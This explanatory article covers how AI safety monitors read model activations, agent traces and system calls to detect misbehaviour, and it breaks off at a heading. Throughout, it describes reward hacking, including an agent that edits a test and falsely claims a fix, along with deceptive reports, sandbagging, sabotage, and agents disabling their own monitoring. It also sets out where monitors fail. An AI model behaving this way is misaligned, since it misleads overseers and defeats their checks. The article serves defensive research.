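# Monitoring model activations and tool-use traces during training and evaluation: what it can and cannot detect

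## What is monitored and which failures the monitor should catch

In AI safety, monitoring means checking what a model does during training or evaluation. A monitor is any system that scores the model's activity and raises an alarm when the score is high. Some monitors work on activations, the numbers that a neural network computes at each layer as it processes text. Others work on the trace (or transcript), which is the ordered record of one run. It includes the prompt, the model's written reasoning if available, each tool call and its result, and the final output.

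Developers and evaluators want monitors because a test score does not show how the model achieved it. A model can pass by cheating, fail on purpose, or claim work it never did. METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, now runs monitors over its test transcripts to look for behaviour that would spoil its results.

### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words converted into integers. The model turns each integer into a vector, a list of typically several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. At each layer the model combines a token's vector with information from earlier tokens and adds the result back to the vector. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer the model converts the last token's vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary.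 The software picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

Most activation monitors read the residual stream. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, index it by layer and token position, so that one activation is, for example, the vector at layer 20 and the last token of the prompt. A model with 64 layers and 5,000 numbers per vector computes 320 million numbers for a text of 1,000 tokens. None of these numbers is labelled, so a monitor needs a pattern that tends to accompany the behaviour of interest. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier trained on activations from labelled examples. Running a probe adds little computation because the model computes its activations anyway, as Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*.

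### Agents, training runs and evaluations

An agent is a language model with tools, such as a command line, and a program that carries out the model's requests. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent works. The program sends the model a prompt, and the model returns either a request to run a tool or a final message to the user. After a tool request, the program runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model returns a final message, which may take hundreds of tool calls. Bolin notes that the agent's main product is often the code it has changed on the user's machine, and the final message may be as short as a sentence.

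Many models write a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that comes before an answer or a tool call. The model generates this text token by token, as it does the answer. The chain of thought is part of the trace, but it shows only some of the computation behind it, because a model can compute something without writing it down.

The same loop runs in training and evaluation, but the score serves a different purpose in each. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, often several times, and a grader scores each attempt. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. A trick that fools the grader earns a reward, so the model will tend to use it more. In an evaluation, the weights stay fixed and people use the score to judge the model, so the same trick misleads them about what the model can do or how safe it is.

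### A running example: the agent that edits the test

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a small program that computes the price of an order. One test fails because it expects 90 after a discount and the program returns 100. The agent opens the files, runs the test, tries one repair that does not work, and then changes the test so that it expects 100. The test passes, and the agent reports that it has fixed the problem.

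Signs of this could turn up in four places, and none of them is conclusive.

Activations may change shortly before the edit. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) studied an open-weight model, Qwen3.5-27B, on coding tasks with deliberately garbled tests that no honest solution could pass. They contrasted activations from sentences in which the model was hacking with activations from sentences in which it declined to hack, and obtained a "hacking direction". They then scored each token by how far its activation pointed in that direction. When they inspected the scores, they found them especially volatile just before the model stated or carried out a hack. But the separate averages for hacking and for declining pointed partly the same way, with a cosine similarity of 0.35 (1 means the same direction, 0 no relation).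 Both kinds of sentence tend to come when the model is about to finish the task, so a detector built from hacking sentences alone might fire on an honest agent that is about to admit failure.

The chain of thought might contain a plain statement that changing the expected value is quicker than fixing the discount, or it might equally contain that idea followed by its rejection. Meek and colleagues had to judge their labelled sentences a second time because some only discussed a hack that the model then rejected.

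The tool calls contain the agent's edits. Under the rules in *FrogNano* (2026), a paper on training a small coding agent, adding a "skip" marker to a test that was already in the project is a sign of reward hacking, but adding one to the agent's own scratch test is not. An agent can also leave the tests alone and change how they run. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists edits to configuration files, timeouts, retries and the selection of tests to run.

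The final files show that the test changed but not why. If the agent had later restored the original file, they would not show the edit.

### The behaviours a monitor looks for

The running example is a case of reward hacking. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) defines reward hacking broadly as satisfying an evaluation signal without fulfilling the intended task. Its categories range from padding an answer to please a grader, through hard-coding answers and modifying tests, to overwriting the grading function so that it always returns a pass.

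The agent's closing report may also be deceptive. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent told to clear out a mailbox that used up its query quota, deleted nothing, and reported that it had deleted every eligible thread. The paper distinguishes falsification (a claim that the record contradicts) from concealment (leaving out a known, material fact) and equivocation (evasive wording about a known problem).

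A model sandbags when it deliberately performs below its ability so that evaluators underestimate it. This is hard to detect because an incapable model also gives wrong answers. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) borrows a test from clinical psychology. A respondent who scores well below chance on multiple-choice questions must know the right answers to avoid them. But small models told to underperform did not score well below chance, and drifted towards particular answer positions instead. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), sandbagging models trained to imitate weaker models escaped detection.

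Sabotage is deliberate damage to the work, or the pursuit of a hidden aim under cover of the assigned task. Experimenters mostly produce it by instructing agents to do it. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies et al., 2026) gave agents an ordinary main task and, in some runs, a secret second task that the user had not asked for. Unauthorised access means opening files, accounts or systems that the agent does not have permission to open. In a coding example from *FrogNano*, the agent obtains the hidden tests used for grading, which counts as unauthorised access whether or not the agent uses them.

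Assistance with misuse differs from all of these because the harmful purpose is the user's. Kramár and colleagues built probes to detect requests whose answers would help a cyberattack. They report that this is difficult because such requests closely resemble valuable questions from people who defend computer systems, and somewhat resemble ordinary coding requests.

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is not itself misbehaviour, but the monitor should catch it because it distorts every other measurement. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, a low count of alarms in testing is weak evidence of how it will behave in use. Evaluators also cannot rely on the model to mention that it recognises a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison by the UK AI Security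 Institute of two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.5 and its successor 4.6. When the institute asked after the interaction, the share of evaluations that the model identified rose from 12.5% for Opus 4.5 to 45.5% for Opus 4.6. The share in which the model brought it up unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%.

The table shows where each failure could leave evidence. "Possible" in the activations column means that a signal may exist, not that a reliable detector does.

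| Target | Activations | Chain of thought | Tool calls and results | Final files or answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Possible, as the model plans or writes the exploit | Yes, if the model states the plan | Usually: the edit is a recorded command | Often; not if the agent restores the files |
| Deception | Possible, when the model states what it takes to be false | Yes, if the reasoning contradicts the answer | Yes for false reports of actions; no for false claims about the model's own goals | Not alone: an honest mistake reads the same |
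| Sandbagging | Possible | Often the best evidence, if the model writes it down | Weak: for instance, giving up with budget left | Weak: looks like inability |
| Sabotage | Possible | Yes, if the model states the aim | Yes for steps outside the task; no if the damage looks like a bug | Only if a reviewer finds the flaw, and an accident can leave the same one |
| Unauthorised access | Possible | Yes, if the model states the plan | Yes, if the record covers the files and network addresses reached | Usually not |
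| Assistance with misuse | Possible for the content of the request; not for the user's real purpose | Sometimes | Yes, if the agent carries out harmful steps | Yes for harmful content; not for its later use |
| Evaluation awareness | Possible, but hard to confirm | Only if the model mentions it | Rarely | Rarely |

METR's measurements support the contrast between reward hacking and sandbagging. On its MALT dataset of labelled agent transcripts, access to the reasoning made a large difference to catching sandbagging but apparently little to catching reward hacking. METR suspects this is because a reward hack has to appear in the code, while much sandbagging never appears in the output. It adds that some sandbagging probably cannot be found in transcripts at all.

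The labels are less settled than they look in a table. Quan and colleagues merged eleven datasets and had to fit METR's "sabotage" label under "deception". A detection rate for "deception" therefore means little unless the reader knows what the labellers counted as deception.

### Act, intention and belief

Anyone with the trace can confirm that the agent in the example changed 90 to 100, which is an act. Saying that the agent wanted to pass without doing the repair is a claim about its intention, and saying that it thought the program was still broken is a claim about its belief. Monitors are often trained on acts, intentions or beliefs and then cited as evidence of one of the others.

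A suspicious action does not always mean that a model is cheating. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) flagged every edit or deletion of a test file on a set of programming problems. In six cases, Google's Gemini had deleted the test script but solved the problem correctly. The most likely explanation is that it had learned in training to clean up after itself. The benchmark also included nine problems whose tests contradicted the task or rejected valid answers, and a model might edit tests like these to correct them.

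An attempted exploit also differs from a successful one. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*, give the example of an agent that deletes a failing test, which works as an exploit only if all the remaining tests pass. They trained several detectors on successful exploits only and asked them to rank attempts above honest runs on the same problem. Where the agent could edit the tests, the detectors scored from 0.133 to 0.650 on a scale where 0.5 is chance, and most of them ranked attempts below honest runs. The same detectors scored 0.962 to 0.998 after training on attempts. The gap was much smaller in a setting where the agent could not edit the tests. During training, attempts are surely the better target, since the developer does not want the model to learn this behaviour even when it fails.

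It is harder to establish what a model believes. Hollinsworth and colleagues train their probes on "knowing falsehoods", statements that the model believes to be false, and explicitly set intent aside. They accept as evidence of a belief that the context states the fact clearly, for example in a tool result, that the model asserts it when nothing pushes it to say otherwise, or that the model's training required it to absorb the fact. Some falsehoods can be identified only with evidence from outside the transcript. For example, two models may deny having a hidden goal in the same words when only one of them has it and is therefore lying.

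Zhang and colleagues instead judge the agent's report against the record of its actions and make no claim about subjective intent. This is easier to check, and a probe trained on their labels detects misleading reports whether or not the agent intended to mislead.

Intention is the hardest of the three. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) reserves "strategic deception" for systematic attempts to cause a false belief in someone to bring about some outcome. The paper gives the example of a dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play. The dog may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may have learned that whining gets the door opened. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice is probably closer to the second case. Role-play raises a similar doubt, because a model told to act as a liar may simply be following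 instructions. Some prompts also seem to change what the model believes, which would make its false statement sincere. Most of the examples available for training detectors could be explained in one of these ways, so a high score on them is good evidence that the detector recognises such examples but rather weak evidence that it would recognise strategic deception.

### How to measure detection

Suppose an evaluator runs 1,000 coding tasks, and the agent cheats in 20 of them by editing the test. A monitor scores every run and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold.

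| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent cheated | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Harmless run | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

Recall, or the true positive rate, is the share of bad runs that the monitor flags (16 of 20, or 80%). The false positive rate is the share of harmless runs it flags (49 of 980, or 5%). Precision is the share of alarms that are correct (16 of 65, or about 25%). The base rate is the share of all runs that show the behaviour (20 of 1,000, or 2%).

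These recall and false positive figures are realistic. METR's best monitors caught 80% to 90% of bad runs at a 5% false positive rate. Yet three out of four alarms in the table are false because harmless runs far outnumber bad ones, and precision drops further as the behaviour gets rarer. Precision on a test dataset therefore does not carry over to real use. In the part of Jiang and colleagues' test data where the agent could not edit the tests, the prompts permitted shortcuts, and 21.6% of runs contained one. With a neutral prompt, the figure was 0.9%. METR also warns that the frequencies in its dataset are not base rates.

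AUROC does not depend on the threshold, unlike all these figures except the base rate. It is the probability that the monitor gives a random bad run a higher score than a random harmless one, with ties counting as half. The table's runs make 20 × 980 = 19,600 such pairs, and AUROC is the share of them that the monitor puts in the right order. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Jiang and colleagues compare only runs on the same programming problem, so that a monitor can't raise its AUROC by recognising which problems are more likely to lead to cheating.

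A probe can have a high AUROC but poor recall at the thresholds people would want to use. Zhang and colleagues' probe for false claims had an AUROC of 0.979, but with the threshold set for a 1% false positive rate, it caught only 18.9% of the deceptive runs. At 2% it caught 56.8%, and at 5% it caught all of them. These false positive rates are per turn of conversation, and runs averaged 16 turns, so the share of harmless runs with at least one false alarm could be considerably higher.

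## Recording activations and tool calls

Detection rates depend on what the monitor can read. A monitor cannot flag an edit to a test file if the record leaves out the command that made the edit. Researchers also cannot apply a new probe to past runs if the activations are gone and the saved text is incomplete.

### What the record should contain

A usable record includes more than the trace. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) count the settings of the scaffold (the program that gives the model its tools) among the agent's inputs. They also recommend saving the grader's input, rubric and decision.

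Kirgis and colleagues warn that it can be hard to reconstruct exactly what an agent saw, because the benchmark, the scaffold and the model provider each supply part of it. This matters for reward hacking because whether an action is cheating can depend on what the agent was told. In the pricing example, changing the expected value from 90 to 100 is cheating if the user wanted the program repaired, but correct if the user had said that the discount no longer applies.

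For that run, the record would contain the following.

| Field | Content | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Model and checkpoint | Model name and the exact saved weights | The weights change during training, so the name alone does not identify the model |
| Full prompt | System prompt, user's request, tool descriptions | Shows whether the agent had permission to edit tests |
| Reasoning | Text before each call, where available | May state the plan |
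| Tool calls | Every command with its full arguments | Shows the change from 90 to 100 |
| Tool results | File contents, test output, error messages | Shows what the agent had seen when it acted |
| Timestamps | Start and end of each call | Put parallel events in order and link them to other logs |
| Subagent logs | The same fields for any agent that did part of the work | The edit may appear only there |
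| Environment settings | Software versions, permissions, network access, time and token limits | Help to separate giving up from running out of time |
| Grading and reward | Grader's input, rule and score | Shows whether the edit paid off |

Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), records most of this. The reference page for its log entries, *inspect_ai.event*, lists fields for the model's input and settings, each tool's arguments and result, completion times and scores. Entries can be nested, so a reader can separate a subagent's work from the main agent's.

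Inspect's default logs are still incomplete. For commands and file operations in the sandbox, the closed environment where the agent works, they keep only 100 lines of input and 100 of output. According to UK AISI's *Log Files*, Inspect also saves the raw requests to the model provider only for the first few calls and for failed calls, unless the user asks for all of them. Anyone who plans to replay the runs should change that setting beforehand.

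Even routine output can matter. In *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) mention AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful agent tasks whose error messages included a folder path containing the word "benchmark". The path revealed to the model that it was being tested, and researchers noticed only later. In their worked example, Dubois and colleagues remove empty and incomplete runs before analysis. For monitoring, it is safer to keep the incomplete runs, since an agent may have misbehaved before the run crashed.

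A text log that stores every prompt in full grows with the square of the number of steps, because the agent's prompt gets longer with each step. If each of 100 steps adds 1,000 tokens, the conversation ends at 100,000 tokens but the log holds about 5 million. Inspect now stores repeated messages once and compresses the file, which UK AISI says makes typical agent logs about ten times smaller.

### How much storage activations need

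Activations take up far more space than text. Consider a model with 80 layers, 8,192 numbers per vector and two bytes per number. For each token it computes

80 × 8,192 × 2 = 1,310,720 bytes,

or about 1.3 MB. A trace of 100,000 tokens therefore produces 131 GB, while the text itself takes up less than 1 MB. A single layer needs 1.6 GB. For an evaluation of 1,000 such runs, the totals are 131 TB for all layers and 1.6 TB for one. These sums count only one residual-stream vector per layer and token, and leave out everything the model computes inside each layer.

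Research projects run into this problem with much shorter texts. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), a study of hidden computation in two large open-weight models, saved activations from all 61 layers but only at 10 to 100 token positions per example. That still took about 50 MB per example and roughly 1 TB in total. The activations and related files for *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) take up about 3 TB. Saving activations during text generation also slowed it substantially, and the local runs took several weeks to months. *H-Probes* (2026) reports similar demands on memory and running time.

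The software library *CLT-Forge* (2026) reduces activation storage by up to 3.6 times by storing each number in one byte and then compressing the files. At the maximum reduction, the 131 GB would shrink to about 36 GB, with some loss of precision. For long agent runs, developers more often have to score the activations immediately, keep only part of them, or compute them again later.

In immediate scoring, a probe reads each vector while it is still in the processor's memory and saves one number per token. At four bytes per score, a 100,000-token trace needs 400 KB. This is the only one of these options that can raise an alarm while the agent is still working. However, the probe has to exist before the run, and the scores alone are of little help if someone later trains a better probe or suspects that a software fault caused a strange score.

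Saving activations from selected layers lets a developer train new probes on those layers later, but not on others. Developers can also save activations for only some tokens, such as the last one before each tool call, or for only a sample of runs. A poor choice of tokens can miss the signal. For example, a record of only the run's last token would miss the volatile scores that Meek and colleagues found just before a hack.

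Developers can avoid storing activations by saving the text and later replaying it through the model, which computes the activations again. Zhang and colleagues replay traces in *AgentDecept*. Replay is faster than generating the text because the model can process many tokens at once instead of producing them one by one. *CLT-Forge* supports both recomputing and storing activations, and finds storage more efficient once researchers use the same activations several times. Replay is probably the better default for a monitor that may examine each old run once or never.

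### What replay loses

Replay reproduces the original activations, apart from small rounding differences, only if the weights, tokens and numerical settings are the same. Omitting the system prompt changes the activations at every later token. Tokenizing saved text again can also produce different tokens, which is a reason to save the token IDs. A developer who did not keep the checkpoint cannot replay a training run exactly. A copy of the model with compressed weights will produce somewhat different activations.

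Outside evaluators may lack part of the text. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) points out that some providers return a model's reasoning only in encrypted form. Without the plaintext, an evaluator cannot recover the activations from the reasoning. The activations recovered for later tool calls will also be wrong, because the model had the reasoning in its context when it made those calls.

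A developer can check a replay by saving the probability of each token that the model chose in the original run and comparing it with the probability in the replay. A clear mismatch would suggest wrong weights, tokens or context. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), a study of small agents that repeat failed tool calls, used a similar check on reused computations. The researchers scored many prompts with the same long opening and reused the model's stored results for the shared part, which avoided recomputing 87% of the token positions on one test set. To check for errors, they recomputed a random sample from scratch and required the log-probabilities to agree to within 0.001, or about a tenth of a percent in probability.

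The loss is greatest when a different model processes the text. Evaluators may have no other option if they can reach the original model only through a provider's interface, which does not normally expose activations. The second model's activations show how that model processes the transcript. A probe on them may well detect that a passage looks deceptive or that a report contradicts an earlier tool result, but it has no access to anything the original model computed and did not write down.

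Hollinsworth and colleagues give the example of two models that deny having a hidden goal in identical words, when only one denial is false. If a third model reads the two identical transcripts, it computes identical activations for both, so no probe on the third model can distinguish the false denial from the true one.

### Tool calls and system calls

A tool log has one entry per tool call. When an agent runs a script, the log contains the command and whatever the script printed. It does not show which files the script opened or which computers it contacted. The script does these things through system calls, which are requests to the kernel, the core part of the operating system that controls access to files, processes and the network. A recorder at the kernel level can log the system calls of every program the agent starts.

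Bühler and colleagues built AgentSpy to do this. It runs the agent in a small virtual machine and records system calls and network traffic. Recording starts after the machine is ready and stops before AgentSpy collects the results. In one run, an agent checking a bibliography executed a short piece of code, which the tool log recorded as a single action. The system-level record shows that the code connected 35 times to Crossref, a database of publications, to look up seven titles.

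The main experiment used OpenAI's Codex agent with three models on 77 tasks, three runs each. For 88 combinations of task and model, all three runs passed the task's tests. Two of the researchers read AgentSpy's reports on these 88 and flagged 16 (18%) for activity unrelated to the task, such as unrequested web searches. In six of the 88 (7%), the agent had read the files used for grading. In 15 (17%), it left some or all of the task's guidance unused, and in two of those it had taken the answer from the benchmark's solution script.

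Passing tests hid a good deal of behaviour, but the comparison was with test results, not tool logs. An agent that opens a grading file with an ordinary command leaves evidence in both kinds of log. The percentages therefore do not measure how much a careful reader of the tool logs would have missed. The researchers turned to the tool log when they could not work out what an agent was trying to do.

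In *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, King, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare application-level evidence (the transcript, prompt and tool list) with system calls. They recorded 4,047 sessions of an agent running Claude Haiku 4.5. Some sessions included attacks from tampered tools, planted text or the user's own prompt. For each session, they kept the transcript, the list of tools offered to the agent and a log of 15 types of system call. They then trained or prompted ten detectors on the application-level evidence, the system calls or both.

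The table gives some of the AUROCs. The first row is for XGBoost, a standard classifier built from decision trees, on kinds of attack absent from its training data. The other rows are averages over all ten detectors on familiar kinds of attack.

| Test | Application level | System calls | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, unfamiliar attacks | 0.703 | 0.750 | 0.850 |
| Tool secretly copies credentials into a log file | 0.586 | 0.976 | 0.970 |
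| Misleading text in retrieved documents | 0.906 | 0.703 | 0.927 |

The credential theft shows up in the system calls but never in the transcript, because the tool reads and writes the files itself. The misleading text shows up in the transcript, because it changes what the agent reads and says, but it causes no unusual system calls. On unfamiliar attacks, seven of the ten detectors did best with both transcripts and system calls, and the other three did best with system calls alone.

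All these attacks come from an outsider or the user. The study did not test agents that cheat or sabotage work on their own initiative, so its figures should not be applied to reward hacking. In the pricing example, the tool log is arguably a better record than AgentSpy's log. AgentSpy's log would show that a program opened the test file for writing, but not the new value of 100, because it omits most operations on files that are already open.

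### Noise in system-level records

An average session in King and colleagues' data produced about 3,500 events, nearly all of them routine. The median harmless session opened files 633 times and the median attack session 674 times. The two groups separated only at the extremes, with 99th-percentile counts of 7,652 for harmless sessions and 235,186 for attack sessions.

Detection rules written for servers work poorly on coding agents. King and colleagues tried the default rules of Falco, an open-source program that watches for suspicious system calls. At least one rule fired in every session, including the harmless ones. The rules flag actions that are unusual on a server, such as opening a command line or writing hidden temporary files, but coding agents do both routinely. Ranking sessions by the number of rules that fired gave an AUROC of only about 0.57.

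Bühler and colleagues also used Falco, but replaced the default rules with their own, which covered secrets, changes outside the agent's working folder, suspicious programs and connections to unapproved hosts. In a test with tampered helper scripts, the agent carried out the harmful behaviour in 18 of 25 runs, and the rules caught 14 of those 18. All four misses came from a change inside the working folder, which the rules allow. The rules raised no false alarms in the 32 runs without harmful behaviour, though a sample of that size is still compatible with a false positive rate of up to about 9%.

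Trained detectors may depend on incidental details of the setup. King and colleagues got their best result on unfamiliar attacks, an AUROC of 0.922, from a small language model fine-tuned on summaries of the system calls. When they replaced most network addresses and temporary file names with placeholders and retrained the model, the score dropped to 0.759. Some of those names are legitimate evidence, so the drop does not prove that the detector had merely memorised the test setup. Another detector, which relied on a count of temporary files, scored only 0.662 on sessions from a different agent program. The original program always created these files, but the new one often did not.

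Each event also has to be matched to the right run. King and colleagues gave every session its own container, an isolated environment with a separate recorder. In a trial of 30 sessions, with three running at a time, they found none of the 8,240 events in the wrong log. Matching events to individual tool calls within a session is harder, and they leave it as an open problem.

The recording itself seems to add little running time. Bühler and colleagues found no significant slowdown in 12 comparisons, each with ten monitored and ten unmonitored runs. But running times varied so much that only a large slowdown would have shown up.

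### Keeping the record out of the agent's reach

When a separate program executes an agent's tool calls and writes the log, the model cannot omit a call that the program has carried out. Bühler and colleagues argue that an agent's own log is evidence only as far as the agent cooperates, which is too strong for that setup but fair where the agent can edit the log file or change the monitor's settings. Coding agents often work with the permissions of the person who started them, which may well allow both. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which agents had weakened their own monitoring, one of which the agent then falsely denied, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

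The recorder should therefore run under an account that the agent cannot use, and send each event straight to storage that the agent cannot change. The studies above only partly meet this standard. King and colleagues ran their recorder in the same container as the agent. They acknowledge that an agent could in principle interfere with the recorder, and they limit their results to sessions in which it worked properly. AgentSpy records events from outside the agent program, but copies its logs out of the virtual machine only after the run.

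Some sandboxes keep such a log themselves. NVIDIA's OpenShell records network connections, program starts and stops, file access decisions, and changes to its own configuration. The configuration entries are useful because they can show when someone loosened the rules.

People also change records, sometimes for good reasons such as a bug in the grader. Inspect's score-editing function keeps the original score for reviewers to see and can store who made each change and why. If a log has a gap, evaluators should count that part of the run as unmonitored, even if no alarm went off.

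## Training a probe to read activations

Developers can train a probe if they have saved activations or can recompute them. They choose a property, collect examples with and without it, run the examples through the model, and fit a small classifier to the activations at one layer. The classifier usually scores each token, so they need a rule for combining these scores into one score per text. Finally, they test the probe on data unlike its training examples, where probes often do much worse.

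### Choosing the property and the examples

A probe learns whatever separates the two sets of examples, which may not be the property the developer intended. In the pricing example, suppose the agent edits the test in every bad run and never opens the test file in a harmless one. A probe could separate these runs perfectly by detecting that the agent is working with a test file. It would then flag an honest agent that reads the failing test before fixing the program. Better harmless examples would be runs on the same task in which the agent opens the test and then fixes the discount.

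*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) builds matched pairs of this kind for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model. Both texts in a deception pair contain the same true statement, cut off five words before its end. Only the system prompt differs, calling the assistant honest in one text and deceptive in the other. Because the system prompt reveals the label, Bajwa and Poesio train the probe only on the tokens of the unfinished statement (7 of 56 tokens in their example). For sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user's false belief, 29% of the harmless replies agree with a user who is right. Without those replies, the probe could learn to detect any agreement, not just sycophancy.

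Real examples of bad behaviour are scarce, so developers often ask a language model to write synthetic ones. In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) used Gemma-3-27B to measure how many synthetic examples a probe needs. Probes that detect high-stakes situations levelled off at 110 to 170 conversations. Probes that judge whether a reply follows the user's instruction needed at least 350, and some were still improving at 590.

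The difference came mostly from variety. For any one kind of conversation, a probe made half its total improvement within about 7 to 11 examples of that kind. But a probe trained on one kind of high-stakes conversation also worked on the other kinds, with an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.80 for instruction following. An unjustified refusal and an embellished summary both fail to follow an instruction, but a probe trained on one may miss the other. Reward hacking may well be similar, since editing a test has little in common with padding an answer. If so, a developer would need examples of each kind of hack.

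### Choosing a layer

The usual method is to train a probe at several layers and keep the layer with the best cross-validation score. In cross-validation, the developer splits the training data into parts, trains the probe on all but one, tests it on the part left out, and repeats for each part. Middle layers often do best. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) found this for probes that classify statements as true or false, across all its models and datasets. Kramár and colleagues simply used the layer halfway through the model.

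Some probes read more than one layer. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) joined activations from all layers into one long vector. They also got better results from the outputs of the components inside each layer than from the residual stream. Single-layer probes need much less storage, and for these Kramár and colleagues recommend saving the training activations to disk so that developers can try many probe designs without rerunning the large model.

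### Fitting the classifier

The simplest classifier needs only two averages. Let μ⁺ be the mean activation of the bad examples and μ⁻ the mean activation of the harmless ones. The difference-of-means direction is

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻,

and the score of a new activation x is the dot product θ·x, found by multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding the results.

If activations had only two numbers, a harmless mean of (1, 0) and a bad mean of (3, 1) would give the direction (2, 1). A new activation (2.5, 1) then scores 2 × 2.5 + 1 × 1 = 6. The harmless mean scores 2 and the bad mean scores 7. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) sets the threshold at the midpoint between these two scores, which is 4.5 here. The new activation scores above 4.5, so the probe flags it.

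Logistic regression instead learns a weight for each number in the activation. It computes

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b)),

where w is the vector of weights, b is a constant and p is the estimated probability that the example is bad. Training looks for the w and b that minimise the average of

−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)],

where y is 1 for a bad example and 0 for a harmless one. This loss is small when p is close to the right label and very large when the classifier is confident and wrong. If training happened to arrive at w = (2, 1) and b = −4.5, the activation above would get p = 1 / (1 + e^−1.5), or about 82%.

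Real activations have thousands of numbers, so a probe can easily overfit. With 8,192 weights and 500 examples, logistic regression can almost always separate the two groups perfectly, even if someone assigned the labels at random. Developers therefore add a penalty for large weights and test the probe only on examples left out of training.

Logistic regression and the difference of means can give different directions, because logistic regression accounts for how much the activations vary within each group. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, describe a correction that does the same for the difference of means, θ. It replaces θ with Σ⁻¹θ, where Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. Suppose the two numbers in the toy case are uncorrelated and have variances of 4 and 1 within each group. The correction then changes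 the direction from (2, 1) to (2/4, 1/1) = (0.5, 1), which gives less weight to the noisier number. Marks and Tegmark prove that logistic regression finds the corrected direction when there is unlimited data and both groups have the same covariance.

Bajwa and Poesio found that logistic regression detected deception and high-stakes situations better than the difference of means did, but the difference of means was better for sycophancy. A more complex classifier does not necessarily help. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, small neural networks did worse than logistic regression.

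### Combining token scores

When a probe scores every token in a text, pooling combines the scores into one. In the table, sᵢ is the score of token i and n is the number of tokens.

| Pooling rule | Score for the whole text | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | (s₁ + … + sₙ) / n | Dilutes a short signal |
| Maximum | The largest sᵢ | One stray token can cause an alarm |
| Last token | sₙ | Misses anything the last activation does not carry |
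| Attention | a₁s₁ + … + aₙsₙ, with learned weights aᵢ that add up to 1 | Can still dilute a signal in a very long text |
| Maximum of rolling means | The highest average over any run of, say, 10 neighbouring tokens | Depends on the window length |

In the toy case, suppose 999 tokens score 2, the harmless mean, and one token scores 7, the bad mean. The average is (999 × 2 + 7) / 1,000 = 2.005, which is far below the threshold of 4.5 and almost the same as the 2 an entirely harmless text would score. The maximum is 7, so maximum pooling raises an alarm.

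With maximum pooling, by contrast, the chance of a false alarm grows with the length of the text. If one harmless token in 10,000 scores above 4.5 by chance, and the tokens are independent, a harmless text of 1,000 tokens has about a 10% chance of a false alarm. For a harmless agent trace of 100,000 tokens, a false alarm is almost certain.

Attention pooling learns which tokens should count. A second learned vector gives each token an importance value qᵢ, and the token's weight is

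aᵢ = e^qᵢ / (e^q₁ + … + e^qₙ).

If the bad token has an importance of 8 and every other token has 0, the bad token gets 75% of the weight in a text of 1,000 tokens. The pooled score is then about 5.7, which is high enough to trigger an alarm. In a text of a million tokens, the same token gets only 0.3% of the weight, and the pooled score falls to 2.015. A probe that works well on short texts can therefore fail on long ones even if the signal is unchanged.

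The effect of pooling depends on the length of the text and on whether the evidence is spread out. *PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) compared 19 pooling rules on 17 concepts, mostly in passages of 300 to 500 tokens. The best rule had an average AUROC of 0.780, compared with 0.764 for the last token. Changing how the direction was computed changed AUROC by about 0.15.

Long technical conversations are harder to classify because harmless expert discussions use many of the same words as dangerous requests, so a few alarming terms can dominate a maximum or weighted average of the scores. He and colleagues studied requests about chemical and biological weapons in exchanges averaging about 3,000 tokens. Their probe averages the eight highest-scoring windows of 16 tokens, so one isolated spike is not enough to flag a conversation. Training also penalises uneven scores in harmless texts. At a 1% false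 positive rate, the probe's recall was 35.55% higher, in relative terms, than that of strong earlier probes that score text as the model generates it. On more general conversations of about 300 tokens, the method gave only a small gain over its closest predecessor and did not always beat the other probes.

### Testing on unfamiliar data

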